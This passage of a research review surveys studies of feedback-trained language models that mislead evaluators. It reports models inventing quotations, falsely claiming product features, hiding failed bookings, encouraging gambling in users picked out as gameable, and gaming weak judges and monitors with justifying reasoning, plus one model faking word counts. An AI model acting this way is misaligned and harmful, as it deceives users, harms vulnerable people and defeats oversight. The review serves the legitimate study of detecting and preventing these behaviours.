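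The quotation checker plausibly contributed to the improvement. Invented quotations were one of the original model's main ways of persuading people, and a reward model that penalises unverified quotations would also penalise invented ones, even without a copy of the story. If so, part of the improvement came from giving the evaluator a new tool, as well as from correcting a fault. Chandna and colleagues did not test the model and the prompts separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and their academic budget was tight.

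They also define reward hacking narrowly, as cases where the reward model's score rises and accuracy falls. If the score rose in the ablation while the model kept guessing, that would still be reward hacking in the broader sense.

### The dispute over "unintended"

Chandna and colleagues argue that these faults put the study in the category it was meant to contrast with. Wen and colleagues had said that the sophistry they observed came from "standard, innocuous practices". A developer who found that a reward model was not receiving the text it was supposed to score would treat this as a serious bug and fix it.

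The version of the critique posted online in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe their models as model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a flaw for study, and say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They maintain that the deception of human judges was still unintended, because they did not prompt, fine-tune or explicitly reward the models for it. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have to do so. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also call intentionality a spectrum and accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

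The reply is right about the researchers' aims. No part of the training was designed to produce deception, and the general reward model was trained on ordinary users' votes. People who rate answers often lack the time to check them against a source, as the judges in this study did.

But the original study also claimed that misleading behaviour emerges under the training developers normally use. The reply does little to support this, since a model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw can show what the flaw leads to, but not how common it is. Raters who skim a document can sometimes catch an invented quotation, whereas a reward model without the document never can. The debate study that the reply cites as a precedent also restricted what its judges could read, but compensated with a tool that verified quotations. And withholding the story from the evaluator doesn't explain why the policy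 saw less than a tenth of it.

The critique overstates its claim that the paper never mentions the missing information. A table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model, and the list does not include the story. Few readers would have concluded from this that the reward model did not receive the story, because the same table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive its opening.

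### What the human results still show

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups without human judges. They accept that feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how much that happens in ordinary training. Their results show that a model with access to the facts learns to use them. They do not show whether the roughly 30% of its answers that were wrong became more convincing.

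As in the worked example with three kinds of answer, a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the critique's footnote, while the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. The share of all answers that are wrong but approved would then fall from 24% to 20%. People would be misled less often, but they would catch only 30% of the model's errors, down from 53%. Finding out whether the corrected training has this effect would take another round of human judging.

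The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found faults there too, but did not repeat the training. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The training also cut off some problem descriptions, about 35% according to the critique's summary and roughly 30% according to its more detailed section. The critics suspect that this contributed to the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

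In this set-up, however, the reward came from running two simple tests rather than from a reward model. It therefore shows what happens when developers reward a model for passing a shallow check and people then rely on a similar one. This is relevant beyond human feedback because many current models train on programming tasks with automatic tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to "predict and hack" the tests that judges write. A simpler explanation is that the reward, which the researchers chose because it resembled what judges do, favoured programs that give the right output for small, typical inputs. Such programs pass most tests that use inputs of that kind, whoever writes them, so the model could pass the judges' tests without representing the judges.

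Neither version of the model received any information about who would judge its answers, so the experiment could have revealed at most a fixed way of answering. The same applies to the reading task, where inventing plausible quotations would have succeeded with any evaluator who could not check them.

### Training solutions that people can check

Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only when its final answer was right. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training.

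The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Excluding four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The contractors reliably told the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones before its feedback training, but were slower and less accurate with its solutions afterwards, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

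This seems to conflict with the finding of Wen and colleagues that training on true correctness misled judges much less, because the two studies measured different things. Unreadable solutions make people unsure. Judges who could say "unsure" did so, which counted as not approving the answer. Contractors who had to choose between true and false had to guess, so they became less accurate even though the solutions were no more persuasive.

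To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game*. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is prompted at random to write either a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role), and should be convincing in both roles. In each round, a new verifier first learns from the solutions of all previous provers to score correct ones above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that verifier.

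Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the other solutions in its batch (including itself). The prover's reward is

- V′ if the score is above average and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky),
- −V′ if the score is above average but the solution does not suit the role,
- −1 if the score is average or below.

Whenever the prover, in its sneaky role, produces a wrong solution that the verifier accepts as correct, that solution goes into the next verifier's training data with the label "incorrect". The labels come from known answers, whereas in ordinary feedback training they would come from the people the solution had just misled.

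Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge. By the end, contractors judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Training worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

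The sneaky prover is a case of intended sophistry. It was prompted to include a subtle flaw and warned that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. In one late solution, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The prover's only mistake was to give the result of the division as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculated that the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and owed $100 each instead of $75.

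In a pilot study with ten contractors, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. This could mean that training against a small model also produces errors that are harder for people to see. But the contractors worked through the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have been tired by the last round.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. This was their closest experiment to ordinary feedback training. They found no significant change in people's accuracy from one round to the next, but the data came from the same flawed pilot. They also compared only provers that had already trained against a verifier, so the result can't confirm or refute a before-and-after effect like the one Wen and colleagues found.

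The game requires problems with known answers, at least during training. Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school mathematics, where a correct solution is usually short and fairly standard. It would be harder to apply to reading comprehension questions about a long story, because the small verifier would need the story as well.

### What persuades people in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which 19 language models argued about political issues. Further training after pretraining made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern on a much smaller scale, but the researchers in this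 study had trained some of the models specifically to persuade. The study therefore shows that directly pushing models to be persuasive can make them less accurate, but it doesn't show that ordinary feedback training pushes them in this way.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with people, including world-champion debaters. The models changed more minds than any group of human persuaders, apparently because they could produce more information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate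 claims accounted for 75%.

The people in these conversations could hardly tell when a claim was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling well informed was about as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The judge who trusted invented statistics about open-access journals was therefore not unusually careless.

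The 2026 study adds evidence about evaluators, though it did not compare models before and after training, and its models were instructed to persuade. If people rate answers the way these participants responded to arguments, a reward model trained on their ratings will give higher scores to answers that make more claims, almost as readily when the extra claims are false.

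## Whether the model's claims depart from its beliefs

Listeners in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when a claim was false, but that doesn't show whether the models represented it as false. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. If the chatbot misread the product data, it made an *error*. If it represents the resolution correctly but says otherwise, it is telling a *lie*. If it calls every television 8K regardless of what it represents about each one's resolution, it is showing *indifference* to the truth.

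Telling errors, lies and indifferent claims apart requires a measure of the model's beliefs that is independent of what it tells customers. "Belief" here means only what the model represents as true. If the measured belief is also wrong, the claim was an error. If the belief is right, researchers can distinguish lies from indifference by comparing many claims with the corresponding beliefs. Consistent lies are the opposite of the beliefs, while indifferent claims are unrelated to them.

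Selective lying is harder to recognise. Suppose one chatbot truthfully confirms the features a product has and lies about the ones it lacks, while another says yes whenever it is asked about a feature, without consulting its data. Both make the same claims, so only evidence about how each arrived at them can distinguish the two.

The difference matters for evaluator modelling because a model can make an error or habitually say yes without representing the customer. A model that lies selectively could use such a representation to work out when the truth would lose it approval.

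### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to its truth. Their index compares two numbers for each statement. The belief p is the probability that the model gives to "yes" when a multiple-choice question asks whether the statement is true. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Then

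index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p where y = 1 − mean p where y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of claims that are "true". This r is the ordinary correlation coefficient for a case where one of the variables is yes or no. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely or consistently reverse them, and the sign of r shows which. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are uncorrelated.

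Suppose a chatbot's beliefs that each of eight televisions has 8K resolution are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The standard deviation of these beliefs is 0.274. If the chatbot says yes to the first four and no to the rest, r is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.274 × 0.5, which is about 0.91.

| Chatbot | Says yes where its belief is | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
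| Lying | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.91 | 0.09 |
| Indifferent | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eager to sell | anything above 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The eager chatbot's claims depend entirely on its beliefs, since it says yes whenever its belief is above 0.1. Its index is still 0.45, because it says yes so often that its claims reveal little about those beliefs. The index would be undefined for a chatbot that said yes to all eight, because there would be no "no" claims to average. A high index therefore shows that a model's claims are a poor guide to its beliefs, but the claims may still depend on those beliefs.

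### The marketplace before and after training

Liang and colleagues applied the index to simulated shopping conversations. A customer who needs a particular feature sees three products and their prices. The assistant also has a table of each product's features. For a controlled test, the researchers varied the table in each of 1,200 scenarios so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A separate language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer.

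The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for customer satisfaction. Although the paper calls this training RLHF, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the preferences. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
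| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. The model's claims rose most where its belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

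The trained assistant claimed a missing feature 30 percentage points less often than one that was present, so it was not completely indifferent to what the table showed. Averaged over the three conditions, it claimed the feature 83% of the time, up from 40%. As with the eager chatbot, some of the rise in the index may come from the assistant being more willing to say yes.

Some misleading replies contain no false claim, so the index does not register them. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. The table listed no filter type for the cheapest vacuum, at $268, but showed that another, at $302, had the right filter. Before training, the assistant recommended the $302 vacuum. Afterwards, it promoted the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and never mentioned the missing entry. Misleading people with selected truths is called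 *paltering*. It became more common and more harmful with training. Other things equal, paltering in a reply lowered the value customers got by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Whether a multiple-choice answer is a belief

These results all depend on the belief question, which asks whether the product has the feature and accepts only "yes" or "no". False claims rose most when the table had no entry for the feature. The right answer in those cases is "unknown", but the model must still divide its probability between "yes" and "no", and the result may reflect a guess about typical televisions or a preference for one of the answer numbers.

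A model could well prefer one answer number, given how strongly Wen and colleagues' reading model leaned towards B. A lean towards "yes" would affect the correlation only if it varied from product to product. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) guard against such preferences by swapping the letters attached to the correct and incorrect options, and then separately swapping their texts. They keep a question only if the model picks the correct text in every arrangement. This makes it much more likely that an answer reflects the content of the options, although a model could pass and still be unsure.

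The trained model itself also answers the belief question. If training had taught it to say yes to every question about products, its measured beliefs would have risen along with its claims, and the index would not have shown the change. A human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude, could likewise give whatever answer its questioner expected.

The marketplace result is less vulnerable to these problems because the facts are in the prompt. Liang and colleagues also measured how closely claims followed the table, without using the belief question. On a scale from 0 to 1, this association fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The finding that claims became less truthful therefore holds even if the belief measurements are rough.

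The index is much less informative in another of their tests, where assistants promote things with known flaws, such as a car whose engine misfires. This analysis used only scenarios that stated the flaw, so a model that read the prompt would believe nearly every statement about a flaw. When beliefs hardly vary, claims can't correlate with them much, however the model decides what to disclose. The scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence of near-total indifference.

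### Feedback after the consequences

The trained assistants came from *RLHS*, which proposed a training method meant to remove the reward for false promises. In ordinary training, the simulated customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, when a false claim about a product's resolution is as pleasing as a true one. In the alternative, the customer first decides what to buy. A language model acting as a simulator then reveals whether the product has the required feature, and the customer says which of two shops gave better service after learning this.

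A false claim can still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't improve the outcome if the simulator works from the product data and ignores the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant claimed. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small assistant model itself.

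The score for real usefulness depends on what the customer ends up with. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When Llama-2-7b was trained with PPO, the average score was −0.71 with immediate ratings and 0.18 with hindsight ratings.

Two hundred people tried two versions of Llama-3-8b in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return their purchase.

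| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most informative because it shows that people were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they saw the results. There was no sign of a problem in their immediate ratings, and the second assistant lost little approval by being honest. However, the shoppers were assigned their requirements and chose among pre-written replies. Real customers spending their own money might react differently to bad news.

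Both versions had the same product tables. The hindsight version used them honestly, which shows that a model of this size could read them, so simple error is unlikely to explain most of the other version's false claims. This comparison does not establish whether the other version lied or had stopped consulting the table.

Hindsight feedback also fails to penalize some omissions. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated customers in training learned only about the product they had bought, so they could not mark the assistant down for leaving out a cheaper one. The researchers also tried revealing every product's features, but outside a simulation few customers ever find out about the better options they missed.

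### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After each answer, a system message prompts the model to write a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained from the offence.

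In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction, so the share of violations it failed to confess to could be higher. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

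OpenAI also tested confessions under a reward that the model could exploit. A weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. During training, the weak judge rated the answers as more accurate while a stronger evaluator rated them as less accurate, which is ordinary reward hacking. The confessions, however, became more honest, and by the end the model admitted to nearly 100% of its violations. OpenAI argues that a truthful account, backed by evidence, is easier to produce than a false one that gets past the judge.

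Most of the failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confession can expose a lie or a shortcut, but a model won't report an error it hasn't noticed. It also wouldn't report conduct that its training had taught it to justify to itself.

Even a truthful confession is imperfect evidence of what the model believed when it answered, because when confessing it can reread the answer, count the words again and find a fault it missed the first time. The judge of confessions is also an evaluator, and if a model could predict which false reports the judge would accept, falsely claiming to have followed every instruction would sometimes score as well as telling the truth. Checking that claim would be as hard as checking the original answer. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data, so the result may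 not hold under heavier training.

### Truth inside sycophantic answers

If a model's reports about itself are doubtful, its internal activations may be a better guide. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of several kinds, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. They then tried these probes on sycophantic answers. To collect those answers, they asked a model a science question twice, first on its own and then after a user with an invented expert biography had named an answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's choice.

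In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on the other kinds, except for sycophantic answers, where they did little better than guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, worked well on all of them. So the model represents sycophantic answers differently from sincere ones, but a probe for factual truth mostly misses the difference. This is one possible reason why the probe that Wen and colleagues tested failed on their feedback-trained model.

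Training after pretraining seems to widen the gap. Probes for factual truth scored 74% on sycophantic answers in the pretrained model and 62% in the released chat model (guessing scores 50%). Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the drop in probe accuracy and the rise in sycophancy could also be separate effects of the same training.

They call a switched answer a lie because the model answered differently when nobody had expressed an opinion. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may revise its estimate in response. The combined probe might then be detecting the user's disagreement with the model's original answer, not that the model represents its new answer as false.

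To find the cause of the switch, Chen and colleagues copied activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time, and recorded where this restored the correct answer. At around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reached the position in the text where the model produces its answer, but the model began to retrieve an answer only at layer 17. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion there. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

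The same heads were active when the user described an answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so this form of sycophancy does more than repeat an option from the prompt. After the user gave an opinion, the heads that retrieve answers encoded the user's choice. The opinion had changed which answer the model retrieved, which looks more like an induced error than a lie.

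A bare "Are you sure?" engaged a largely different set of heads, several of which strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This comes closer to a model giving up an answer that it still represents as right. But Chen and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the heads may have encoded which answer the model had just given rather than which answer was correct. The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

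### Knowing the fact and knowing the judge

Suppose better probes proved that a chatbot represents a television as lacking 8K resolution while telling a customer that the television has it. The chatbot might still make a claim it represents as false simply because such claims scored well in training, without representing the customer at all. Testing whether the chatbot represents its judge would require a different experiment.

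In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions together with a user's mistaken belief. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The mistaken belief moved the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both conditions, and a separate check confirmed that the models had understood who the audience was.

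The models also deferred to claims that did not come from the user, and did so more often when the source seemed credible. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, the models mostly chose the source's. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. This suggests that factual sycophancy is largely a tendency to give too much weight to any claim in the context. If so, many sycophantic answers are errors that the user introduced, and the models need not be trying to please anyone.

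The experiment can't rule out an approval-seeking habit that training has made automatic, since such a habit would operate regardless of who received the answer. The models in both conditions were also told that only factual correctness would count, so they had little reason to treat the two audiences differently. A model would have a stronger incentive to do so when a user wants reassurance about a quarrel, and might well give a private grader a different answer in that case.

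## Misleading only the users who can be misled

A model gains most from telling its evaluators apart when they want opposite answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who differed in this way. Some rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit in users who rewarded this, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and to give everyone else sound advice.

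### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers and at most press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that trains a model on answers individually labelled good or bad. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

In each round, the chatbot holds a batch of conversations with different openings, and a language model playing the user rates every reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, so 160 conversations yield ten of each. KTO makes the replies with thumbs up more likely and those with thumbs down less likely, and the updated chatbot starts the next round. The chatbot's input never includes the rating instructions, so training finds better-rated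 replies only through random variation in the chatbot's output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings, covering four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit such as gambling or overspending | To encourage the habit and stop mentioning its consequences |
| Booking | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To pretend it had succeeded, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of the trip |
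| Advice | Conversations in which the user tried something risky and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting involves the kind of hidden error that Lang and colleagues analysed, because the user can't see that the booking tool has failed. The chatbot did not have to discover this, because its instructions stated that users cannot see error messages and would not know of an error unless the chatbot told them.

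### When 2% of users reward encouragement

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit, so they split the users into two groups. They call a user *gameable* if a chatbot can win the user's approval by harmful means. The opening of each conversation included notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier conversations, giving the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users' traits suggested independence.

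The rating model received different instructions for each type of user. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, and the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

The trained chatbot encouraged gameable users about as often when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share. Some invented ratings show why this pays:

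| Policy | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

In the earlier software example, the agent gained little by telling evaluators apart. Here, encouraging everyone is disastrous, and the chatbot must distinguish between users to earn a higher average rating than it would by giving sound advice. The gain is only 0.12 points, which a developer could easily overlook.

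In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the research team suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share of all users. Similarly, a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. If that is right, a large service provides many examples to learn from, since 2% of a million conversations is 20,000.

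### Removing the word "gullible"

A note that a user is gullible comes close to telling the chatbot which users it can exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore trained further versions with other differences between the two groups:

- With no notes at all, but openings that made the user's type fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the openings made the type hard to tell, it struggled if it had only one reply, but had no trouble with two.
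- When both groups had identical openings, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal the type, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, it again learned faster than with the original descriptions.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had slowed the learning by making a safety-trained model more careful.

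These controls show that the chatbot didn't need a description of the user as gullible, but half of the users in them were gameable, so they don't show that it could pick out a 2% minority from subtle hints. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gains 6 points with a gameable user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any hint in that direction is enough. When only 2% are, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A favourite colour that always matches the user's type meets that requirement, but a few ambiguous remarks probably would not.

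### A learned cue or a belief about the person

The chatbot treats users differently, so it has more than a fixed habit. It may have learned to link certain cues directly to certain responses, or it may infer what each user wants and respond to that.

The colour experiment supports the direct link. Liking red doesn't indicate that someone wants approval for gambling, so the chatbot can only have learned the connection from the ratings, and the rule "red, therefore encourage" is enough to explain its behaviour. The version trained on character traits also followed its cue when nearly everything else pointed the other way. Williams and colleagues invented a user who had never taken a certain dangerous drug, opposed it, and would be killed by it according to thousands of doctors who were certain of this. But the notes also described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, and the chatbot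 recommended the drug in 19 of 20 samples. A system predicting his approval would have had good reason to warn him, although someone who believes whatever the chatbot tells him might have approved of either answer.

On the other reading, the chatbot learned from the ratings that people who like red want reassurance, and it reassures anyone who seems to want it. This would explain how it managed when the openings were identical and it had to infer the user's wishes from the conversation. It would also help explain why a chatbot trained only in the advice setting went on to lie about failed bookings, which suggests that training taught it something broader than a response to one cue.

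Language models seem to represent what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a request for personal advice, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. They then trained probes to read such assumptions from the models' internal activations, and could reduce flattery by adjusting the activations along the directions they found. A chatbot that already represents "wants validation" might learn to connect red to that representation more easily than it would learn a separate response to red. However, adjusting the assumption that a user wants objectivity had the opposite effect to the one Cheng and colleagues expected, so the directions may not correspond exactly to their labels.

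Researchers could use the same technique to decide between the two readings. They would train a probe for "wants validation" on unrelated conversations, then apply it to the chatbot trained on favourite colours. If mentioning red raises the chatbot's internal estimate that the user wants validation, they would cancel the rise while leaving the information about colour intact. The encouragement would then stop if it depended on a belief about the user, and continue if the chatbot was responding to the colour directly.

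A simpler version of the test needs no access to activations. A user who likes red would write that they want to be talked out of gambling and will resent reassurance, in words unlike any in training. A chatbot with only the direct link should encourage them to gamble anyway. Williams and colleagues ran neither test.

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about users without a cue in the prompt. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust. One version of the model, built around antisocial users, attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while no other version did so for more than 2%. Researchers could also test whether the colour-trained chatbot uses beliefs about what people who like red want by giving it new ones.

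### Reasons that follow the reward

Williams and colleagues took a version of the chatbot trained with 10% gameable users and told it to reason on a private scratchpad before replying, which it had never done in training. With gameable users, it wrote plans to leave out the dangers and reassure them, and it nearly always justified this as good for the user. In a few samples, it instead wrote that its motive was control over the user.

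This is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because the instructions told the chatbot to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal until it reached "the root" of its motivation. With milder instructions, its reasons were shallow and vague. A model pressed this hard for a motive will give one, whether or not that motive influenced its reply. Williams and colleagues call the chatbot's way of justifying rewarded replies *motivated reasoning*, a psychology term for building a case for a conclusion one already favours.

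Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this more directly by having Llama 3 8B reason during training as well. They rewarded one copy for choosing safe options and another for choosing risky ones, then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, both copies increasingly ignored the principles while arguing that their choices complied with them. The same happened with immediate and delayed rewards, and with harmful requests. Because copies trained in opposite directions both justified their choices, the reasons probably came from the trained behaviour rather than causing it. The therapy chatbot's remarks about dependent patients may likewise be a justification for a response that the cue had already triggered.

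Such reasoning can also mislead an evaluator that reads it. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of the same small model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it caught a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

### Why filtering and safety data fell short

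Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale on which anything above 2 was removed. In a fourth version, they counted conversations the judge rejected as thumbs down. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

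In the therapy and politics settings, the judge worked well and the remaining conversations were mostly harmless, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour. Suppose the judge removes everything above 2 on the scale, and users prefer mildly encouraging replies that score 1.8 to cautious ones that score 1.2. Every remaining example is acceptable, but users give the more encouraging replies a thumbs up and the more cautious ones a thumbs down. Training on these ratings favours more encouragement, and the chatbot can become more encouraging than any of the examples. The team concludes in its post that removing harmful examples may not be enough if slightly worse answers consistently beat slightly better ones among those that remain.

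In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering with the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie that users would eventually discover. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination, and users might never notice this. The judge let many of these replies through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

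Standard tests did not reveal the change either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study of five chatbots, along with a test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data made the scores better than before training, although the chatbot was still harmful to gameable users.

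A chatbot that misbehaves only in response to a cue will pass any test that leaves the cue out. In the comments on the post, one reader asked what would happen if the tests included context from users who can be misled. Someone guessed in reply that the scores would be much worse. The team thought it would be practical for a developer to run such tests regularly on the notes a chatbot keeps about each user, but expected them to miss some of the harm.

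### Simulated users and paid raters

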